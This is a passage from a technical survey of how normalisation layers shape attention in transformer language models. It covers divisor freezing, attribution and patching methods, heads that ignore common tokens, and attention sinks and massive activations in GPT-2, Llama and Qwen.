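The first part treats the key token as if it were at the query's position and uses the divisor it would have there. The second part corrects for the difference in position. Its divisor $\bar{\sigma}_j$ is the one position $j$ would have with a token embedding of typical length, so it is the same for every token. For a fixed query, the first part therefore depends only on the key token and the second only on the key's position.

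A typical divisor can be wrong by about 20%, but this error only affects the second part, which is small when the two positions are close, because nearby positions have similar embeddings. The error is zero when the query attends to its own position. A typical divisor therefore suits the first layer of GPT-2, where most heads attend mostly to the last 50 tokens.

Gibson compared the approximate and true attention patterns of heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 on 100 random texts. The total variation distance between them was typically about 0.05, so the approximation moved about 5% of the attention. The resulting error in a head's contribution to any later neuron is at most this distance times the gap between the largest and smallest contributions from individual tokens. If those contributions range from −2 to 2, a distance of 0.05 gives an error of at most 0.2.

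These six heads were a favourable case, because they spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. If the true divisor is 20% larger than the typical one, a score of 0.5 should be 0.42, which barely changes the weight. But a score of 10 should be 8.3, and a key with that score would get more than five times too much weight compared with a key scoring zero. So the result does not show that a constant divisor would work for head 1, which gives matching tokens very high scores.

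Under the approximation, each weight in a head's attention pattern is proportional to a position factor times a content factor, which separates position from content. The position factors alone give the pattern the head would have if every token were identical, which Gibson calls the positional kernel. For a query of "the" at position 500, some first-layer heads have kernels that focus on nearby tokens, while others have kernels that decay slowly with distance or are almost flat. The preference for nearby tokens that Kamoda and colleagues describe therefore varies in strength from head to head.

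The six heads have such similar kernels that Gibson could combine them into one summary of the preceding text. He used one shared kernel and took the softmax denominators (the sums that make the weights add up to one) from a single sample text. Across 1,000 texts, the estimated and true contributions to later neurons had a median correlation of 0.95. The estimates were worse for texts with an unusual share of common words. For a neuron that responds to religious texts, the estimates were consistently too low on the Bible.

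### Why deeper layers need a frozen divisor

The six-term split works in the first layer because each vector is the sum of only two embeddings. By the twelfth layer of the smallest GPT-2, each vector is the sum of two embeddings, 132 attention head outputs and eleven feed-forward block outputs, or 145 vectors if we ignore constant biases. The comparison term between two positions then has 145², or 21,025, parts.

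All these parts share the same two divisors. The divisor at each position depends on the lengths of all 145 vectors and the dot products between them, so it doesn't split into a separate share for each vector. Researchers usually run the model on a text, record the divisor at each position and treat it as a constant. Normalisation is then a fixed linear operation on that text, and the parts again add up exactly to the score.

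Freezing the divisor hides any effect a component has by changing it. Token B from the earlier example had the vector (2, 14, 0, 0) and a divisor of 7.07. Suppose one component wrote the 2 and another wrote the 14. The head reads only the first coordinate, so with an effective query of 4 the token's score is 1.13. With the divisor frozen, the component that wrote the 2 accounts for the whole score. But if the second component had written nothing, the divisor would have been 1 and the score 8.

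Using a derivative instead of a frozen divisor only partly solves this. The derivative measures how the score responds to a small change in each component, including the effect of that change on the divisor. Multiplying each component by its derivative gives about +1.11 for the 2 and −1.11 for the 14. These values correctly show that the 14 lowers the score, but they greatly underestimate the effect, since removing the 14 raises the score by almost 7. They also add up to zero instead of 1.13, as they would for any vector, because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the normalised result.

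### How recent attribution methods treat normalisation

Attribution methods divide a model's output, or one of its internal values, into contributions from different parts of the model. One such method, *DePass* (2025), writes every residual vector as a sum of components and follows each one through the model. It applies the recorded RMSNorm divisor to each component separately and keeps the original attention patterns, so it can trace what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did.

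In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain the attention scores themselves in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few recognisable features, a constant and an error. Each score then becomes a sum of products between the query's features and the key's features, plus products involving the constants and errors. If a normalisation layer comes first, they replace it with a linear approximation and add its bias to the constant. Freezing the divisor is the kind of approximation that lets the features' contributions add up this way.

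In one example from Kamath and colleagues, several heads attended to the correct option in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. In these heads, key-side features for a correct answer interacted with query-side features for needing to answer such a question, and also with the query's constant. The researchers infer that these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the query. The interaction with the constant closely resembles a query-independent term, but the constant differs slightly from $c_Q$ because it also includes whatever the autoencoder treats as common to all tokens.

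This method explains attention scores but not attention patterns, since a head may attend to a token either because that token has a high score or because the other tokens have low ones. Kamath and colleagues can look up the contributions at every position, but they don't have an automatic way to find the ones that matter to the pattern.

Another approach is to analyse the vectors after normalisation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) takes the average vector at each position just before the query and key matrices, then treats each token's vector as this average plus a deviation. This splits every attention score into four parts. The part that pairs an average query with a key's deviation shows which tokens a head favours regardless of the query. The part that pairs a query's deviation with the average key is usually similar across key positions, so it largely cancels out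 in the softmax.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start even later in the computation, with the queries and keys. They look for small groups of directions in which a particular kind of information in the query matches the same kind in the key.

Neither method requires freezing the divisor, because the model has already divided the vectors. But neither shows whether a key is short because the token contains little of what the head reads or because its divisor is large. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* acknowledges that it does not yet treat LayerNorm in detail.

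### Patching a divisor from one run into another

Patching can measure the effects that freezing the divisor leaves out. Researchers run the model on two texts of the same length that differ in one word, and record each token's divisor and its vector before division in both runs. They then repeat the first run using one token's divisor from the second run, keep that token's vector before division unchanged, and recompute the attention pattern.

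In the earlier example of a previous-token head, a different word shortened one token's vector, which pushed its score above the previous token's. Patching the shorter vector's divisor into the run with the original word would reproduce this switch, and patching the original divisor into the run with the new word would undo it. If the new word had also changed the component that the head reads, patching the divisor would reproduce only part of the change. The researcher could then patch the numerator alone and compare the effect of each patch with that of patching both.

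The divisor at a position affects that token's query, key and value in every head of the layer. To isolate the divisor's effect on how other tokens attend to that token, a researcher has to patch only the token's key, ideally in one head at a time. They should also measure the attention pattern in that layer before looking at the final output, because later heads may compensate. When Kamath and colleagues altered features in some heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, other heads appeared to compensate. After the researchers froze the patterns of those other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads.

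Patching shows that a divisor caused a change in one head for one pair of texts, but not how common such changes are or which earlier component changed the divisor. It can also create a combination of values that no text would produce, so a patched vector can be longer or shorter than normalisation allows. The larger this mismatch, the weaker the result is as evidence of the model's ordinary behaviour.

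### Comparing one position with another

Raw scores from different queries are not comparable, because adding the same number to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax output. Suppose one query gives three keys scores of 12, 11 and 10, and another gives them 3, 1 and −1. The first key has a higher score with the first query, yet it gets 67% of that query's attention and 87% of the second's. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* removes this arbitrary offset by subtracting each query's average score before plotting.

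Attention weights have a different problem, which is that a key loses weight as the text grows, even if its score stays the same. This happens because a query at position $i$ has to share its attention among $i$ keys, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) sets out. If a key scores 3 and all the others score 0, it gets 69% of the weight among 10 keys, 17% among 100 and 2% among 1,000. A graph of this key's weight would seem to show the head scoring it lower at later positions.

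One solution is to compare two keys in the same row, since the logarithm of the ratio of their weights equals the difference between their scores:

$$\ln\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im}$$

This difference does not depend on how many other keys there are. Another measure compares each weight with $1/i$, the weight it would have if attention were spread equally across the keys. In the example, the key gets 6.9 times its equal share among 10 keys and about 20 times among 1,000, so this ratio also changes with length, but it rises while the weight itself falls.

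The number of visible keys also affects averages over a whole text. Tao and colleagues measured how much attention 7-billion-parameter models gave to the first key, averaged over layers, heads and query positions, in texts of 32 to 512 tokens. Even a head that spread its attention equally over all visible keys would give the first key an average of 12.7% in a text of 32 tokens and 1.3% in a text of 512, because early queries have few other keys to attend to. Comparing raw percentages across lengths would therefore be misleading. Tao and colleagues compared models at the same length. In all 55 combinations of text length and type, QK-MAP, their alternative to QK-norm, gave the first key less attention than both other designs they tested.

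The first position can distort other averages because it often receives so much attention. If a head gives the first token 90% of its weight and two others 6% and 4%, and an intervention changes those two to 2% and 8%, the total variation distance is only 0.04. Excluding the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one gives a change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8), a distance of 0.4. Researchers who want to know how normalisation affects attention to the content of a text should report both distances.

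The first token can also distort an average divisor. Suppose its divisor is 10 and every other token's is 1, roughly the ratio seen in GPT-2. In a text of ten tokens the average is 1.9, which is far from every token's actual divisor, while in a text of 1,000 tokens it is 1.009. An experiment that replaced the divisors with their average would nearly halve the ordinary tokens' keys in the short text and leave them almost unchanged in the long one. Excluding the first token from the average and keeping its own divisor avoids the problem.

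## How can a head come to ignore particular tokens?

An attention head ignores a token when almost every query gives it close to zero attention. Normalisation can contribute through its bias, divisor or scale. The clearest evidence comes from the first layer of GPT-2, where some heads give common words lower scores whatever the query is. There is much less evidence for deeper layers and for models without biases.

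### What counts as ignoring

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a definition of ignoring needs a threshold. One reasonable choice is to say that a head ignores a token if the token gets less than a tenth of an equal share of attention from at least 95% of the queries that can attend to it. With 100 visible keys, an equal share is 1%, so the token would have to get less than 0.1%.

The definition of an ignored token has to cover almost all queries because most heads give most tokens very little attention from any one query position. For example, a previous-token head gives almost no attention to the token ten places back, but it gave that token nearly all its attention nine positions earlier.

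An attention sink can make a head seem to ignore everything else. Suppose the first token scores 8 and 99 other tokens score 0. The first token gets 96.8% of the weight and each of the others gets 0.03%, which is below the threshold. But the head gives the 99 tokens equal weight, so if we leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights, each gets 1/99 of the total.

*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) describes heads in which queries from ordinary tokens have a similarity of about 0.50 with the sink's key and about −0.20 with ordinary keys. The sink's value vector is small, so a head that attends mostly to the sink adds little to the residual stream. Such a head is temporarily inactive, which is different from ignoring a particular word.

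### Attention and contribution

A token can also get plenty of attention and still have little effect. If $\tilde{v}_j$ is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix, the head's output is

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_j$$

A token with 60% of the attention weight and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the head's output, which is less than the 0.1 added by a token with 5% of the weight and a value vector of length 2.

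Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found many such cases in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads often attend strongly to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Across 992 Wikipedia sequences, the attention this token received and the length of its value vector had a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, of −0.69. The heads that attended to it most therefore tended to get the least from it. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06.

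BERT handled common words in a similar way. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common, and rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of the value vector but only 0.06 with attention. Common words therefore got about as much attention as rare ones but contributed less to the output, because their value vectors were shorter. When the researchers left out special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so rarer words did get slightly more attention.

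BERT's attention layers take normalised vectors as input, and these all have the same length before the scale and bias are applied. The value vectors of common words must therefore be shorter because of the directions of their normalised vectors.

Value vectors also differ in direction from one another, and they can partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take this into account by measuring how far each token moves the output in the direction it finally takes:

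$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{|\tilde{v}_j|}{|o_i|}\,\cos(\tilde{v}_j, o_i)$$

These contributions sum to one, but some can be negative. Suppose a sink has a value of −0.5 along some direction and an ordinary token has a value of 2. If the sink gets 60% of the attention weight and the ordinary token gets 40%, the output is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5. The sink then contributes −60% of the output and the ordinary token 160%.

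In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing the tokens with the largest contributions harmed predictions more than removing those with the largest attention weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions for tokens after the first, while attention multiplied by the cosine explained 83%. For the first token, attention alone explained 8%.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found that the first token's value vector points slightly against the others, with a cosine of about −0.2. In the example above, the two values would cancel completely if the sink got 80% of the weight. When they set the first token's value to zero in most layers, the model's predictions got worse. They conclude that sinks actively suppress information, but the predictions could also have worsened because later layers had come to depend on the nearly constant vector the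 sink supplies.

Contributions are the better guide to whether a token matters to the output, but only attention weights can show whether a head ignores it.

### What can lower a token's score

The most direct cause is a strongly negative term in the token's attention score that does not depend on the query, and so lowers the score equally for every query. Removing this term should therefore raise the log ratio of the token's attention weight to a given other token's weight by the same amount in every row of the attention matrix.

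Dividing a token's key by a large number pulls its attention scores towards zero, so this can make a head ignore the token only if other tokens score well above zero for nearly all queries. That may be unusual, since *KeyDiff* found that most scores in decoder models are negative. If the large divisor is responsible, replacing it with one of ordinary size will restore attention to the token.

The head may also lack access to the information that distinguishes the token. If commas differ from other tokens mainly in dimension 5, and the scale or the key weights are zero there, the head can't use that difference to raise or lower their attention scores. Commas then lose attention if other tokens score highly for other reasons. Neither removing the query-independent term nor changing the divisor restores the missing information.

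Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested how much a few dimensions can affect attention. In the smallest GPT-2, on texts of 40 tokens, the first token received an average of 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of the text, measured in layers 4 to 11. The first token's vector has extremely large values in three dimensions. When the researchers set the key weights for those dimensions to zero, the first token's share fell to 36.7%. Zeroing the key weights for three random dimensions left it at 56.3%.

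3 of the model's 768 dimensions accounted for about a third of the attention to this token, but muting them didn't make the heads ignore it. The experiment changed the key weights directly, so it shows what muting a dimension can do, but not that a learned scale has done this in any trained head.

### Common words in the first layer of GPT-2

Kamoda and colleagues provide the best evidence for the query-independent term. For every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, they calculated the part of the term that comes from the token embedding and compared it with how often the token occurs in web text. In the first layer, the Spearman correlation was −0.68 for head 7 and −0.31 for head 1. Common tokens tended to have lower terms, which reduces their attention scores for every query. Kamoda and colleagues use frequency as a rough measure of how uninformative a token is, so these heads may be shifting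 attention towards more informative words.

A correlation doesn't show how much lower the common tokens score. In a text of 100 tokens, half common and half rare, with otherwise equal scores, lowering the common tokens' scores by 2 points would leave them with 12% of the attention in total, or about 0.24% each. That is a quarter of an equal share, so the head would attend to them less but not ignore them. If their scores were 3 points lower, each would get 0.095%, just under the threshold.

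A good match could still outweigh the handicap, especially in head 1, which gives very high scores to copies of the current token. Head 7 is more likely to ignore common words because its comparisons between tokens are weaker and its correlation with frequency is stronger.

Rare tokens have larger embeddings in GPT-2, with a correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding. LayerNorm evens out these lengths, but the query-independent term still tracked frequency when LayerNorm was applied to the token embeddings alone. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that the frequency information is stored somewhere other than the embedding's length, which leaves its direction.

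Some of it could also survive through length, because the actual model applies LayerNorm to the sum of the token and position embeddings. This fixes the length of the whole vector, but not the length of the token's part. Suppose the position embedding has a variance of 1 and is at right angles to the token embedding. The token's part is then 71% as long as the whole vector if the token embedding has a variance of 1, and 82% as long if it has a variance of 2. A rare token's part therefore stays somewhat longer after LayerNorm.

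*Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)* plots the same kind of term against the length of the token embedding, and finds a positive correlation in most first-layer heads, especially heads 7 and 10. This agrees with the frequency result, since rare tokens have longer embeddings. But the derivation leaves out LayerNorm. Without LayerNorm's division, a longer embedding that points the right way automatically gets a larger term, so the plot can't separate the effect of length from the effect of direction.

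### A deeper head that hardly uses its biases

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied L10H7, a head near the end of the smallest GPT-2. When the model is about to repeat a word from the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it attends to "love" and makes the model less likely to predict "love" again.

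The researchers tested the head's weights on single tokens. They used the vector that represents a prediction of the token as the query, and the output of the first feed-forward block for that token alone as the key. They scaled both vectors to the length that LayerNorm would give them. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token's own key scored highest. Including the query and key biases barely changed the results.

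This is evidence against a large role for the query-independent term in L10H7, although the test was narrow. It recorded how highly each token ranked for its own prediction, and a strong match can still rank first even if the head lowers the scores of common words by several points. The key bias couldn't have changed the ranking, because it adds the same number to every key's score.

The simplified keys were also a poor substitute for the real ones. McDougall and colleagues looked at the tokens the head attended to most in texts where it mattered most. These tokens received 21% of its attention on average. When they kept only the part of each key input that matched the simplified version, the median change in that attention was a drop of 9 percentage points.

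Another experiment by McDougall and colleagues suggests that L10H7 may, after all, attend to some tokens more than others regardless of the query. They recalculated the head's attention using only the part of each query that represents a prediction of the key token, which reproduced 25% of the head's effect on the model's output. They then allowed for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted a separate multiplier and bias for each token in the vocabulary. This raised the figure to 61%. A bias fitted for each token acts as a query-independent term, but the researchers made these changes together, so it's unclear how much the biases helped.

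### Other layers and models without biases

The query bias matters in GPT-2's deeper layers, at least for attention to the first token. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the query biases to zero in every layer, attention to the first token fell from 56.3% to 25.1%. The layers they examined include the one containing L10H7. Their result is compatible with the L10H7 finding, because the L10H7 test compared ordinary vocabulary items and had no first position. A query bias can direct a head's attention to the first token and still make little difference to how the head ranks other tokens.

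The experiment is also limited evidence about ignoring particular tokens, because the query-independent term is much higher for the first token than for the others. The others therefore all lose attention together, as they do beside any sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues did not test whether the heads give common words lower scores. They also changed the early layers, so some of the fall may come from later layers receiving different vectors.

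A newer case comes from image classifiers, where each token is a patch of an image. Herr and colleagues observed that attention in the last layers of such a model concentrates on the same few tokens for nearly all queries. They had added a query-independent score to each head, and they used it to decide which tokens the head could skip. In one version, heads kept 90% of the tokens in the first layer and gradually fewer in later layers, down to 10% in the last. The models retained most of their accuracy.

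So heads in deep layers can do without most tokens, whatever the query. But Herr and colleagues added the score themselves and trained the models further with it, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary query bias makes heads skip tokens. The skipped tokens also differed between images and between heads.

In language models, attention scores have a formal query-independent term only if there are biases, which practitioners rarely include in attention, according to *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025). Qwen2.5 is an exception, with biases in its query, key and value projections. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) reports that the key bias dominates the length of Qwen2.5's keys. Because Qwen2.5 uses rotary embeddings, this constant bias can make a head favour certain distances. It doesn't come from the normalisation layer,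 since RMSNorm has no bias.

Llama has no such biases, but its query weights could use a constant feature of the residual stream instead, as Ran-Milo and colleagues also suggest. A Llama head could therefore lower the attention scores of common words, as GPT-2's head 7 does. Researchers could test this by taking the dot product of each token's key with the head's average query and comparing it with word frequency. They would need to do this separately for each distance, because the rotation makes the dot product depend on distance. None of the studies above includes this measurement.

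### Testing a particular head

To test whether normalisation makes a head ignore a token, a researcher can first exclude the sink and check that the token still gets almost no attention from nearly all queries. The researcher can then replace the query-independent term in the token's score with the average for ordinary tokens, and replace the normalisation divisor used for its key with the average for ordinary tokens in that layer, making these changes separately and together.

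Suppose the rivals each have a comparison score of 2 and a query-independent term of 0. The ignored token would have a comparison score of 2 and a term of −4 with an average divisor, but its divisor is twice the average. The results are:

| Change | Token's score | Rival's score | Token's weight relative to a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 | 5% |
| Average query-independent term | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 | 37% |
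| Average divisor | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 | 2% |
| Both | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 | 100% |

The query-independent penalty is the main cause here. The large divisor lowers the comparison score but also weakens the penalty, so restoring the divisor alone makes the token's position worse. A researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that the divisor was helping the token. Once the penalty is gone, restoring the divisor raises the token from 37% to equality.

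If the token still gets almost no attention after both changes, the cause is the comparison between queries and keys. The researcher can then check whether the folded key weights use the dimensions that distinguish the token, or whether the head's queries never align with its key.

The average divisor should again exclude the first token. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* also treats that position separately when replacing divisors with an average. Each replacement raised the model's loss from 3.0 to as much as 3.5, and sometimes to around 5, before further training brought it down. To avoid these side effects, the test should change one key in one head and measure attention in the same layer.

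The ratio between the token's weight and a competing token's is a better measure here than total variation distance, which would be small even if the token went from 0.05% of the attention to an equal share of 1%. It also helps to repeat the test on similar tokens that the head does attend to, because a change that raises the weights of the ignored token and the others equally doesn't explain why the head ignores that token.

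In GPT-2, the test can't separate LayerNorm's bias $\beta$ from the bias of the query projection. For any vector $\delta$, the replacements

$$\beta \to \beta + \delta, \qquad b \to b - W\delta \;\text{ for each of the query, key and value projections}$$

leave every query, key and value unchanged. The same penalty could therefore come entirely from $\beta$ in one version of the model and entirely from the projection bias in another. The divisor has no such ambiguity, because all these versions divide each token by the same number.

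## Why does the first token draw so much attention, and what part does normalisation play?

Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Normalisation contributes to this in at least two ways. In the first layer of GPT-2, an unusually large divisor raises the first token's score. In the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, normalisation turns the first token into nearly the same vector in every text, and heads can learn to match that vector. But models trained with other kinds of normalisation also attend heavily to the first token, so normalisation is probably not the underlying cause.

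### How common the pattern is

An attention sink is a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning. Researchers usually count sinks using the method from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). They average the weight that a head gives the first token over all query positions, and say the head has a sink if this average exceeds a threshold, often 0.3. In a text of 64 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an average weight of only 0.074, so a text this short would not by itself push a head over the threshold.

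In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied a much stricter threshold of 0.8 to Llama 3.1. Even so, 46% of heads had a sink in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

The same tokens often have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that two dimensions of the first token exceed 1,000 in Qwen3-235B. These values appear early, last through most of the model and disappear near the end. Sun and colleagues traced them to the fourth of the 64 blocks in Llama 2 7B. The 62nd block cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign.

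The fourth block is the feed-forward block of layer 2. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that attention to the first token and the length of that token's vector both jump at around layer 2 in this model. The timing suggests that the massive activations cause the sink. However, a vector's size alone can't attract attention, because normalisation divides it out before the vector reaches the attention block.

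### GPT-2's first layer: a large divisor

In GPT-2, Kamoda and colleagues found that the variance of the position embeddings is exceptionally high at position 0 and exceptionally low at the last. They suspect the last position is undertrained, because GPT-2 never had to predict a 1,025th token. The high variance at position 0 gives the first token a large divisor in layer normalisation.

The first token's attention score would be negative without the normalisation layer's division. Dividing by a large number brings the score closer to zero, which can put it above the scores of other tokens.

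Suppose the position-alone term, before division, is −6 at position 0 and rises by 0.1 with each later position. The divisor is 6 for the first token and 1 for the others. The first token scores −1, while the tokens at positions 1 and 20 score −5.9 and −4. If nothing else affects the scores, a query at position 20 gives the first token 69% of its attention. With a divisor of 1, the first token would get 1.5%.

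Kamoda and colleagues describe this as an "if-then" condition in which the division sharply raises a key's score if the key is at position 0 and otherwise has its ordinary effect. The condition applies to every query and every head in the layer. But the division raises the first token's score only in heads where that score is negative and the extra variance lies mainly in directions the head doesn't read.

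Longer texts can override the condition, because the position-alone term keeps rising for nearby tokens while the first token's score stays the same. In the example, the token at position 50 scores −1, as high as the first token. A query at position 50 gives the first token 8.7% of its attention, and a query at position 100 gives it only 0.06%. Kamoda and colleagues found a similar effect in the position terms of the real model. In the heads they examined most closely, a query at position 500 gave the first token almost no attention after the softmax. They conclude that whether the first layer uses the sink depends on the head and text length.

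Their evidence comes from the model's weights. A direct test would compute the first token's key with an ordinary divisor and check whether its attention falls, as it does in the example. The explanation also covers only the first layer. In GPT-2's deeper layers, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that much of the attention the first token receives comes from a few extremely large values in its vector, which is closer to what happens in Llama.

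### Llama and Qwen: a nearly fixed key

Sun and colleagues explain the sink in Llama and Qwen models as a chain of steps that starts with the first token being able to attend only to itself. Every head therefore gives it a weight of 1, so the attention block's output at that position is the same linear function of the token's normalised vector in every text. Sun and colleagues found that the early attention blocks push the first token's vector towards a particular direction, which triggers the next step.

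Almost any token can start this process. In tests of every vocabulary item at position 0, between 98.4% and 99.9% developed massive activations, depending on the model. The same items rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed since the start of training.

Full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations later in a text, partly because of the RMSNorm layer's learned scale. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the scale, so multiplying by it makes them unusually long. For example, a scale of (3, 1) turns the normalised vector (1.34, 0.45) into (4.02, 0.45), which has a length of about 4.0. The vector (0.45, 1.34) has the same length before scaling, but only about 1.9 afterwards. In several early heads, the token with the longer vector then attends mostly to itself, which isolates it almost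 as much as if it came first.

Next, an early feed-forward block writes the huge values. In these models the block has the form

$$F(\hat{x}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\hat{x})\odot W_{\text{up}}\hat{x}\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For large positive inputs, SiLU returns almost the same number, and for the affected tokens it left the vector nearly unchanged. The block then multiplies pairs of linear functions of $\hat{x}$ and adds up the products, so its output grows with the square of its input. In the few dimensions with massive activations, a single direction $s$ accounts for nearly all of the output:

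$$F(\hat{x})_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\hat{x})^2 = \lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the normalised vector with the scale folded into the weights, $\theta$ is its angle to $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a constant for dimension $k$. In Llama 2 7B, $d$ is 4,096, so a token with $\cos\theta = 0.5$ gets an output of $1{,}024\lambda_k$, while a token with $\cos\theta = 0.05$ gets about $10\lambda_k$. The affected dimensions share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

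Later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the large values persist in the residual stream until a block near the end cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to a single layer and finds that their direction stays stable afterwards.

RMSNorm then removes most of the remaining differences between these tokens. Suppose a vector has 100 dimensions, with values of 2,000 and 1,000 in two of them and 1 or −1 in the others. Its root mean square is about 224. Dividing by this reduces the two large values to 8.9 and 4.5, and the others to about 0.004 in size. Reversing the sign of every small value would barely change the result, since the two normalised vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.99996. Doubling the two large values would barely change it either, so the exact size of the massive activations hardly matters once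 they dominate the vector.

The head's key is then nearly constant as well. It is approximately a sum over the few dimensions $C$ that hold the large values:

$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx \sum_{k\in C}\hat{x}_k\,\tilde{W}_K e_k$$

where $\tilde{W}_K e_k$ is column $k$ of the folded key matrix. Training can adjust these few columns so that most queries in a head score highly with the resulting key. This is different from what happens in GPT-2's first layer. There, the large divisor matters because it brings the score close to zero. In Llama, the head reads the dimensions that hold the large values, and these survive the division, so the score can be well above zero.

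A sink's key can score highly because of its direction, even if it is short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys but points in a direction much closer to the queries. Suppose a query has length 10 in a head with 100 dimensions. An ordinary key with length 10 and a cosine of −0.1 with the query scores −1, while a sink key with length 4 and a cosine of 0.6 scores 2.4. The sink then gets about 30 times as much weight as each ordinary key.

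Only some heads have such an alignment. Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with t-SNE maps of the queries and keys in one sink head and one ordinary head. Because t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances, these maps are weaker evidence than the team's measurements of the earlier steps.

### Sinks without massive activations

To test whether sinks need massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. One model added a second RMSNorm to each block's output (sandwich normalisation). Another also did this, but normalised the queries and keys (QK-norm) instead of the block's input. A third replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately and has no divisor.

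| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation with QK-norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Attention sinks do not require massive activations. All four models had many sinks and predicted text about equally well, as measured by perplexity, although the largest activation fell by as much as 98%.

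The sandwich model is the least convincing case, because a value of 520 may still be large enough for the usual mechanism. If the other 4,095 entries are about 1 in size, a single value of 520 gives a root mean square of 8.2, so normalisation still shrinks the other entries considerably. With a value of 3,818, the root mean square would be about 60. The DynamicTanh model is a stronger case, since a large entry can't make it shrink the others. Its heads still used the first token as a sink, but Sun and colleagues did not work out how.

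Sinks and large activations don't depend on the particular feed-forward block either. With a GeLU block, which has no separate gate, 69.3% of heads had sinks and the largest activation was 3,369. In a model made only of attention blocks, 73.9% had sinks and the largest activation was 637. In that model, the large values built up over several layers rather than in one step.

Sinks and massive activations also responded differently to changes in training. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens raised the share of heads with sinks to 63.3% but cut the largest activation to 1,848. Turning off weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training, cut the share of heads with sinks to 33.8% but raised the largest activation to 12,275. That increase is hard to reconcile with *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which attributes the growth of massive activations to weight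 decay.

### Head size and text length

Increasing the size of each head made sinks much more common. With 32 heads per layer, sinks occurred in 4.1% of heads when each head had 8 dimensions, 27.9% at 32 dimensions and 46.0% at 128. Larger heads also make the whole attention block larger, so Sun and colleagues ran a second comparison with the total number of dimensions fixed at 4,096. Sinks occurred in 11.0% of heads when there were 512 heads of 8 dimensions, and in 52.1% when there were 16 heads of 256.

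They suggest that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. This explanation fits their account of how queries attend to the sink and also applies to models without massive activations.

The results on text length are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues varied which positions counted towards the training loss:

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
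|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When the loss excluded early positions, the share of heads with sinks fell sharply. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. A head that specialises in nearby words can put its spare attention on the first token instead of on distant, irrelevant ones.

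But they measured all sinks in 64-token texts. The models in the last three rows had never had to make predictions at those positions, so their heads may have behaved differently there. These models could still have had strong sinks at position 2,000 or 4,000, so the results don't show that training on long contexts removes sinks.

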